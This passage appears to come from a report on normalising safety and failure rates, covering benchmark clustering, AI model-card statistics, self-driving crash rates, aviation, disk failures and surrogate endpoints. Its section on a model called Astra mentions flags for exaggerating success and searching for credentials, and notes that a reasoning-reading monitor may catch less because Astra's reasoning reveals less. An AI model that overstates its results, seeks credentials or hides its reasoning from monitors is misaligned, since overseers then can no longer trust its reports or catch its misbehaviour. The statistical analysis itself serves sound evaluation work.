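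Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared templates on school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different details. When a small model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across samples. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The estimated correlation between results on problems from the same template, ρ, was about 0.74, so these 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

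The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects. The typical ρ was about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Testers therefore need to measure ρ instead of assuming a standard correction.

A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every family has the same result. Qiu therefore estimates ρ from earlier tests, and for SWE-bench the public results of a few other systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. OpenAI could check whether Astra's less severe flags cluster in particular projects. If failure depended entirely on the project, and the 54,218 tasks came from 2,000 projects, the upper bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, about 27 times the simple bound.

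*Best Practice* (2026), government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises that more test items increase statistical power and more diverse items support broader conclusions. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in its publication AI 800-3. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, separates "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance on the larger population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

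Suppose a tester samples 50 responses to each of 100 prompts, and all 5,000 are harmless. For those 100 prompts, the upper bound on the average rate of harm is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. But the tester has tried only 100 prompts, so up to 3% of similar prompts could produce a harmful response every time.

Published results often omit the data needed for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many were harmful. If a prompt counted when any of its responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

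Kaur also warns against counting the steps of an adaptive attack as separate trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last reply, has run one trial, so 100 failed messages would not justify an upper bound of 3%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. Researchers have made the same calculation for the miles a self-driving car would have to drive. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that proving the reliability of life-critical software statistically would take an impractical amount of testing.

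Suppose the target is one failure per billion hours, as it is for the most critical functions of an airliner. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years. If the software failed during the test and engineers fixed it, they would have a new program and would need to start again.

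Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling number of failures as engineers fix bugs, but still require too much testing. Combining several separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but engineers cannot simply assume they do. AI developers who rely on layers of safeguards face the same difficulty. If a model fails on one in 1,000 attacks and a filter misses one in 1,000, the combined failure rate is 1 in a million if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if a tenth of the attacks that succeed against the model also get past the filter.

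Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level of safety, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

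A long clean record is also a weaker guide to the future than it may seem. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m are also clean is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 54,218 tasks without a failure, the chance of another 54,218 without one is therefore only about 50%. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not from the test.

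These limits apply to passive testing, in which failures appear at their natural rate. A skilled attack can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would find a harmful output in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But testers need to know both percentages, which means trying the campaign on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

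Public use can also provide the billions of trials that testing cannot. A chatbot that writes a billion responses a day would produce 3 billion in three days. If the developer could detect every failure and found none in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in a billion, but the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

### From rates to totals

Multiplying a rate by the amount of use gives the expected number of harmful events. If people gave Astra 100 million coding tasks a day, a rate at the upper bound of 55 per million would mean 5,500 severity-4 actions a day. A rate 1,000 times lower would still mean about five or six a day. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can make an unlikely event practically certain to happen eventually.

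A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

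The share of messages is a third of the share of users, even though it uses the broader definition, so it makes the problem sound smaller. Most people who are considering suicide also ask ChatGPT about other things, and those messages enlarge the denominator. If the average user sent 25 messages a week, 0.05% would be about 10 million messages a week. A company needs the number of people to plan crisis support and the number of messages to plan how many to review.

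The number of people affected in a year depends on how many return from week to week, which the weekly share does not measure. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week and about 62 million if different people appeared each week.

Both of OpenAI's percentages measure exposure, meaning how often ChatGPT has an opportunity to help or hurt someone at risk, not how often it causes harm. If it responded badly to 1% of those 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week.

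Anthropic's 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude used a third denominator, the number of conversations. It found severe potential for "reality distortion", where a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or roughly 1,150 in the sample. The study assessed only the conversations, so it does not show how many people came to believe something false. Some of the cases could also be false alarms by the automated judge.

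The number of people affected again depends on how the cases cluster among users. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week. If every affected conversation belongs to a different person, about 1 in 130 users is affected each week. If all ten of each affected person's conversations are affected, the figure is 1 in 1,300.

Total harm can rise while the rate falls. If a new model halves the rate of harmful responses and use triples, the total rises by 50%. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for conversations about suicide and self-harm follow this pattern. For Astra, the rate of flags at severity 3 or above was 53% below Sol's. If employees gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many similar tasks as they gave Sol, the total number of these flags would rise.

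A person deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the rate of harm, because other people's use does not change their own risk, while a health service preparing for the consequences needs the total. The total can rise without people being worse off. If patients use a chatbot in place of a website that gives worse advice, harm from chatbots can rise while harm from bad medical advice falls.

### Relative and absolute change

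Higher-severity flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, a relative drop of 53%. In absolute terms, the rate fell by 0.07 percentage points, from 0.135% to 0.063%, or one fewer flag for every 1,390 tasks. The results differ for milder misbehaviour, such as exaggerating success.

| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −30% | −5.84 points |
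| 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | −53% | −0.07 points |

The relative fall is larger for serious misbehaviour, but the absolute fall is about 80 times larger for mild misbehaviour. Flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra, but neither column shows this.

The fall from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally likely to produce each of the 107 flags, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. Using the same tasks for both models strengthens the comparison, because tasks on which both were flagged don't contribute to the difference. The size of the improvement is less certain. Treating the flags as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 30% to 69%. If related tasks produced a design effect above about 3.7, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

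The monitor could also create a difference by missing more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. It judges misbehaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 50% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 68. The improvement would disappear if the monitor's recall on Astra were 47% of its recall on Sol. OpenAI's monitoring tests do not show a gap this large on ordinary coding work, but the significance test accounts only for chance, so it cannot rule one out.

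Readers need the counts to make these checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page for the same launch, reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misbehaviour in more than 54,000 tasks, but leaves the number of flags and the rate for each model to the full system card. A fall from two flags to one would fit this description and could easily be luck. A fall from 20,000 to 10,000 would also fit and would be conclusive, but the model would still have seriously misbehaved in almost a fifth of its tasks.

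Relative changes also depend on whether a developer reports successes or failures. On one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, a relative increase of less than 4%. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a relative reduction of 94%. Both changes describe the same results, so a developer should publish the underlying rates and the number of attacks.

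### When harms differ in severity

A single rate gives every event in its numerator the same weight, regardless of severity. Combining the two rows for Astra gives about 7,420 flagged tasks (13.7% of the total), of which more than 99% are mild. If serious flags rose tenfold, from 34 to 340, the combined rate would rise only to about 14.2%.

One solution is to weight each severity level. If a mild flag counts as 1 and a serious flag as 100, Astra's total is about 10,800, a fall of 40% from Sol's 17,900. But the weights are hard to justify, and a level with no observed cases can add more to the total than all the others combined. The rule of three allows for up to three severity-4 actions in 54,218 tasks. If each counted as 10,000, they could add as much as 30,000, nearly three times the rest of Astra's total.

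Another solution is to look separately at a model's worst results. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three language models, two of which were also among the 11 being tested, judged the answers. The judges' assessments produced scores from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the four scores for each answer as follows:

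H = 1 − (1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethics)(1 − unreliability)

risk = −ln(1 − H)

Answers that do badly in several ways therefore get a higher risk. The logarithm spreads out the risk scores of the worst answers, so an H of 0.9 gives a risk of 2.3 and an H of 0.99 gives 4.6. The main measure, CVaR95 (conditional value at risk), is the average risk on the 5% of prompts where the model did worst.

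Suppose one model has a risk of 0.1 on each of 100 prompts, and another has a risk of 5 on two of those prompts and zero on the other 98. Both average 0.1. The average over the five worst prompts is 0.1 for the first model and 2 for the second, because the second model's harm is concentrated in two answers.

This table gives the results for five of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's total risk that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

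| Model | Average risk | Average of worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better average than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail. Abhishek and colleagues cite such reversals as a reason not to rely on averages, and report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their published table gives little support for this. The two measures rank all 11 models in the same order except for this pair, whose tails differ by only 8%. The highest average is also about 14 times the lowest, compared with only five times for the tail.

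The tail average may still be useful for setting a limit, as the researchers suggest. A hospital could reject every model above a chosen tail risk and then compare the rest on other grounds. It should not treat the scores as rates of real harm, because Abhishek and colleagues say they are not. They also note that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer, and that some models ranked close together are statistically indistinguishable.

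The logarithm also makes the tail very sensitive to the judges' most extreme scores. A score of 0.99 on one kind of harm adds 4.6 to the risk, while a score of 1 adds 13.8, the maximum the researchers' version of the formula allows. The tail average covers only the answers the test produced. If a model gave a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 901 independent prompts would produce no such answer about 41% of the time.

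## Accident and failure rates in vehicles, aviation and computer hardware

Engineers have long measured the safety of cars, aircraft and computer hardware in failures per mile, per flight or per hour. Critics have found faults in all of these rates, and researchers have developed corrections for some of them. AI developers can use several of these corrections, but others depend on a physical unit of exposure that AI models lack.

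### Disengagements per mile

When a company starts testing a self-driving car on public roads, a human test driver sits behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed or the driver has to take control for safety. Since 2014, California has required companies to report their disengagements and test miles every year, and journalists soon began to rank companies by disengagements per mile.

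Automotive World gives the 2019 rates as 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo, 0.082 for Cruise and 38.8 for Lyft. Lyft's rate was about 500 times Waymo's, but the companies tested on different roads and gave their drivers different instructions. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* points out that a disengagement can mean either that the driver prevented a collision or that the driver was merely worried about one.

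Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 20 times in 10,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems imminent, and they take over twice in the same distance. The second company looks ten times safer by takeovers per mile, although its testing is more dangerous.

Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, made a similar complaint in 2020. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, and that the measure was pushing companies to test in easier places. He also argued that when streets are complex enough, even an attentive driver can hardly avoid touching the wheel (GM Authority, 2020).

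Companies both promoted and criticised disengagement rates. Waymo (2019) presented its fall to one disengagement per 11,017 miles as progress, but a year later the company said the metric gave no relevant insights, according to Reuters. Cruise was still advertising its own rate after Vogt's criticism. The Robot Report quotes it as averaging one disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, with none in the last three months. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path, and Cruise lost its driverless permit. Counting how often test drivers took over was unlikely to show how a car with no driver would behave after a collision.

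California has now dropped disengagement reporting. The annual reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million test miles, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

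The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that companies must report when a test driver takes over because a system has failed, and when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it. They must also report hard braking during tests and total miles, including miles driven by cars already in commercial service. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Dividing it by all miles would therefore give too low a rate for a company that tests mostly on slower streets, so a fair rate would divide by miles on the faster roads alone.

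### Tesla's miles per crash

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports that gave the average number of miles between crashes with and without Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but that a human must supervise at all times. From mid-2018 to early 2021, cars using Autopilot went between 1.46 and 2.35 times as far between crashes as cars using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

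Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Goodall (2023) estimated how much this explained the gap in crash rates between Autopilot and manual driving in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. In a study that recorded the driving of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. In a larger study of ordinary drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

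If Autopilot had no effect on safety, the two crash rates would be in proportion to these sums:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

manual driving: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37% lower. In Tesla's figures, it is 43% lower. Dividing one ratio by the other leaves an advantage of only about 9%, and Goodall's full calculation gives 10%. That 10% is uncertain because the freeway shares come from few cars and the ratio of 2.01 comes from drivers without Autopilot.

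Comparing Teslas with other cars also requires adjusting for the driver. Using a survey of 424 Tesla owners, Goodall estimated that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. He did not compare Tesla's rates directly with those of the general public because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, and said this included nearly any crash above about 12 miles per hour.

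The definition of a crash could decide how safe Autopilot looks compared with ordinary drivers. Autopilot averaged about 26 crashes per 100 million miles. In the study of ordinary drivers, the freeway rate was 29 for airbag crashes alone and 386 for all crashes serious enough for a police report. Autopilot therefore looks about as safe as an ordinary driver under the first definition and nearly 15 times safer under the second.

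Tesla later changed the comparison group too. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines a January 2023 revision that replaced the old categories with two, driving with Autopilot and driving without it. For the second quarter of 2020, Autopilot's crash rate was 50% below that of manual driving with active safety features in the original figures, and 68% below that of all manual driving in the revised ones. Most of the change came from the manual rate, which rose from 44.1 to 61.3 crashes per 100 million miles.

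The higher manual rate is odd because it is close to the old rate for cars with no active safety features running, even though Teslas switch on emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. Goodall considered several explanations, including different rules for classifying crashes and missing data, but could not settle on one without Tesla's counts of crashes and miles.

Federal data alone are not enough to compare companies' crash rates. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles driven. Streetsblog (2022) noted that Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while some other makers wait for customers' claims. Tesla's count is therefore probably more complete than theirs.

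Even perfect records would leave a selection effect in comparisons between Autopilot and manual driving. An article in the AI Incident Database suggests that drivers may take over from Autopilot on roads with sharp curves or poor markings, or in heavy rain. These harder miles then count as manual, and any crashes on them make Autopilot look safer by comparison.

### Waymo and the human benchmark

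Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so their crash rate does not depend on when a human takes over. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, the number expected if average local drivers had driven the same distance in the same places.

On that basis, Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 the benchmark predicts. About three crashes caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the predicted 58.

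| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The benchmark varies more than threefold between cities, so Waymo's rate must be compared with that of human drivers in the same city. Comparing its Los Angeles rate with the human rate in San Francisco would show a reduction of 87% instead of 65%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, and leaves freeways out of the benchmark because its cars have driven few miles on them.

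Both rates in a comparison must also count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles, because a typical crash involves more than one vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

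The reduction differs greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404, or 96% fewer. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, only 48% fewer. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark, although Waymo has fewer of them per mile.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types once a crash has occurred, notes that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total only if its rate falls proportionally more than the total rate does. Anyone who looked only at shares might therefore wrongly conclude that self-driving cars are unusually prone to rear-end crashes.

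Much of this method follows the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind. It mainly requires the crash and mileage data for the two groups to match in outcome, geography, road type and driving conditions. The checklist also recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash. If one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has lowered the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

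Waymo describes RAVE as a consensus of researchers, but its lead author, Scanlon, works for the company. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies with an exposure denominator as stronger evidence than raw crash reports, but cautions that dividing by miles is not enough, because the result still depends on how the researchers built the benchmark and where the cars operated.

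A major uncertainty is how many human crashes go unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, which could account for some of the differences in the table.

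Critics also object that Waymo's cars drive only in favourable conditions. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that they travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow, and the benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day. The average human driver is also a low standard for some purposes, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like a benchmark of sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel.

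*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models with modern safety features. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer therefore explains little of the difference, though Waymo took part in the study alongside the insurer Swiss Re.

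The 82% reduction would disappear only if the human benchmark were 5.6 times too high. No single objection seems large enough to explain an error of that size, and the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on these streets. That evidence does not cover freeways, which need their own benchmark. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have published one for use once there are enough freeway miles. The crash rate also omits harm without a collision, such as a stopped car blocking an ambulance.

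Waymo sometimes claims more than its data support. In a September 2026 blog post, it claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This number is the difference between the actual crashes and the benchmark's prediction, so it carries all of the benchmark's uncertainty. It also assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles.

The company also argues that its service could increase total crashes only by raising overall mileage by more than 80%. This does not follow, because the effect depends on what each ride replaces. At the published rates, Waymo could drive 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk of a crash from the first mile.

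### How many miles are enough

Road deaths are so rare that demonstrating a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the policy research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Its benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are at least this safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

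This is the easiest case, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock's figures for harder comparisons reach hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

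Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the easiest case, but with paying passengers on board. Average US drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so a count of one or two would be very weak evidence about Waymo's fatality rate. Waymo says it does not have enough miles for a separate result on fatal crashes, so it bases its conclusions on injuries, which are common enough to compare.

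The calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objected that no company would put a car on the road without good prior reasons to trust it. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. This approach helps only if the earlier evidence is sound.

### Flights, hours and kilometres

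Aviation safety rates can use several denominators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, reports accidents per million departures. US authorities usually measure the safety of private flying in accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Comparisons with other forms of transport often use deaths per passenger-kilometre (one person travelling one kilometre).

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In 2000 the magazine *Modern Railways* published British figures by Roger Ford, based on a government survey, that people still quote in arguments about flying.

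| Mode | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Rail | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |

Flying was about three times as dangerous as driving per journey, but about 60 times safer per kilometre. The comparison reverses because flights were much longer than car journeys. Dividing the first column by the last gives an average length of roughly 2,300 kilometres for a flight and 13 for a car journey.

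A traveller choosing between driving and flying needs to compare the risks over the same distance. At 3.1 deaths per billion kilometres, a 500-kilometre drive carries a risk of death of about 1,550 in a billion. Even if a flight of that length were as dangerous as the average flight, at 117 in a billion, the risk of driving would be about 13 times as high. The true ratio is probably smaller, because long drives are mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads. The figures are also decades old, so they are more useful as an illustration than for choosing how to travel today.

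Risk per kilometre is also a poor guide to the risk of an individual flight, because accidents are concentrated around take-off and landing. In Boeing's annual summaries of jet accidents, roughly half of fatal accidents happen during final approach and landing, which take up about 4% of a typical flight. A 5,000-kilometre flight has the same number of take-offs and landings as a 500-kilometre one, so it is not ten times as risky.

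Suppose take-off and landing together carry a risk of 0.9 accidents per million flights, and each hour in the air adds 0.01. A one-hour flight then has a risk of 0.91 per million and a ten-hour flight 1.0. Per hour, the long flight looks about nine times safer, although its passengers face slightly more risk. An airline could halve its accident rate per hour by switching to longer routes, without making any flight safer. Departures are therefore the better denominator for comparing airlines, while hours are more useful for a hazard that grows with time in the air, such as engine wear.

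The numerator also needs correcting. A rate of fatal accidents counts an accident that kills one of 200 passengers the same as one that kills all 200. A rate of deaths gives more weight to a crash that kills everyone on a full aircraft than to one that kills everyone on a half-empty aircraft. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, proposed adding up the share of passengers killed in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. The result is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. If two airlines each make a million flights, and one has a crash that kills all 50 people on board while the other has a crash that kills 50 of 200, the risks are 1 and 0.25 per million.

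A rate based on very few accidents is imprecise, whichever denominator is used. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident. Its crash in 2000, after fewer than 100,000 flights, raised its fatal accident rate from zero to more than 10 per million flights, one of the worst rates and far above that of common jets. Neither rate was a precise estimate of its safety.

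### Disk failures in the field

Disk manufacturers advertise reliability as mean time to failure (MTTF), often a million hours or more. MTTF describes the failure rate during a disk's normal service life, not how long a disk is expected to last. An MTTF of a million hours, or 114 years, means that about 0.88% of disks should fail each year. Manufacturers estimate MTTF from short, accelerated tests of many disks, usually assuming a constant failure rate.

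*Disk Failures in the Real World* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared manufacturers' reliability claims with replacement records for about 100,000 disks at large computing sites and internet services, some of them covered for five years. The disks' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours, which imply annual failure rates of 0.58% to 0.88%. Actual annual replacement rates usually exceeded 1%, were commonly 2% to 4%, and reached 13% on some systems.

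Replacement rates can exceed failure rates because customers sometimes return disks that work. Schroeder and Gibson cite one manufacturer that found nothing wrong with 43% of its returned disks. If the same share applied to a replacement rate of 3%, the failure rate would be 1.7%, still about twice the highest datasheet figure. The definitions of failure also differ because a manufacturer wants to know whether the disk was defective, while an operator has to replace any disk that stops working in its own system, whatever the cause.

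Schroeder and Gibson also found that replacement rates rose steadily from early in the disks' lives. Engineers had traditionally expected a "bathtub" curve, with many failures at first, then several years at a low constant rate, then a rise as the disks wore out. A single MTTF therefore did not fit any particular year, and a young fleet would look more reliable than an old fleet of identical disks.

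Weeks with many disk replacements also tended to follow one another. This matters to anyone who stores copies of data on several disks and assumes that the disks fail independently. Expensive and cheap disks had similar replacement rates, which led Schroeder and Gibson to suspect that operating conditions mattered more than the type of disk.

The effect of age on disk failure is hard to establish because old and young disks are often different models. *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, Google, 2007) reported annual failure rates of 1.7% for disks in their first year and over 8% for those in their third. It also cautioned that the mix of models varied with age, so some of the difference might come from unreliable models rather than wear. Following one model over time would separate the two effects. These disks are now obsolete, so the percentages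 are a poor guide to current hardware.

### From miles to tokens

Several of these corrections also apply to AI models. Goodall's adjustment for road type is the same calculation as weighting failure rates by how often users make each kind of request. Comparing one model's harmful responses with another's failed prompts creates the same mismatch as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. A developer's pre-release tests resemble a disk's datasheet, and records of real use should replace them as soon as they exist, with the same care over what counts as a failure.

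Other corrections depend on the mile being a fixed unit. A freeway mile is safer than a city mile, but a mile is the same distance for every car, and two cars can drive the same road. Tokens vary in size because each model family splits text differently. If one model's system divides an answer into 1,000 tokens and another's divides the same answer into 1,300, the second model has a 23% lower rate of harm per token for identical words. Conversations vary too, since one model may finish a job in two turns and another in ten. The closest equivalent to a journey is a completed task, such as answering one medical question or fixing one bug, with every model attempting the same set of tasks.

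AI models also have no human benchmark like Waymo's. Police and highway agencies have recorded crashes and traffic for decades, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often friends, websites or doctors give harmful advice. Researchers can ask people and models the same questions, but the results don't show how often either gives harmful advice in ordinary life.

A model's parameters stay the same until its developer changes them, so it doesn't wear out as a disk does. Its failure rate can still rise as users bring new kinds of request or attackers share new jailbreaks, so a rate measured at release goes out of date. Developers can follow the disk researchers' example by reporting the rate separately for each month after release, without assuming that it will follow the same curve as disk failures.

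The clustering of failures carries over most clearly to AI models, because copies of a model share their flaws, as cars running the same software do. According to California State Assembly staff, Waymo cars stopped on roads across San Francisco in December 2025 when a power cut knocked out the city's traffic signals. Such an event barely changes a per-mile rate averaged over a year of driving, but the city had to deal with all the stopped cars at once.

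## Surrogate measures that stand in for harm

A better denominator can correct a badly normalised rate, but not a rate that counts the wrong events. Surrogate measures can have this second problem. They are quantities measured in place of harm because they are easier or quicker to observe. For example, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is easy to calculate, but people care about refusals mainly because they expect them to prevent injuries and crimes. If refusals are only weakly related to those harms, the refusal rate will be a poor measure of harm whatever its denominator.

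Most rates in AI safety are, to some degree, surrogates for harm. A test counts a response that explains how to make a bomb as harmful, but the response hurts nobody unless someone follows the instructions.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have thought hardest about when a surrogate is good enough. A trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, to justify this substitution, the effect on the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's effect on the real outcome.

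*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this into four conditions. The treatment affects the real outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, and the outcome depends on the surrogate. Finally, once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome. In symbols, the last condition is:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

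Here λ is the hazard of the outcome at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. Two patients with the same blood pressure history must face the same risk of death, whichever drug they took.

The last condition is much harder to meet than the others. A surrogate can predict the outcome very well in untreated patients and still fail, because a treatment may affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the surrogate.

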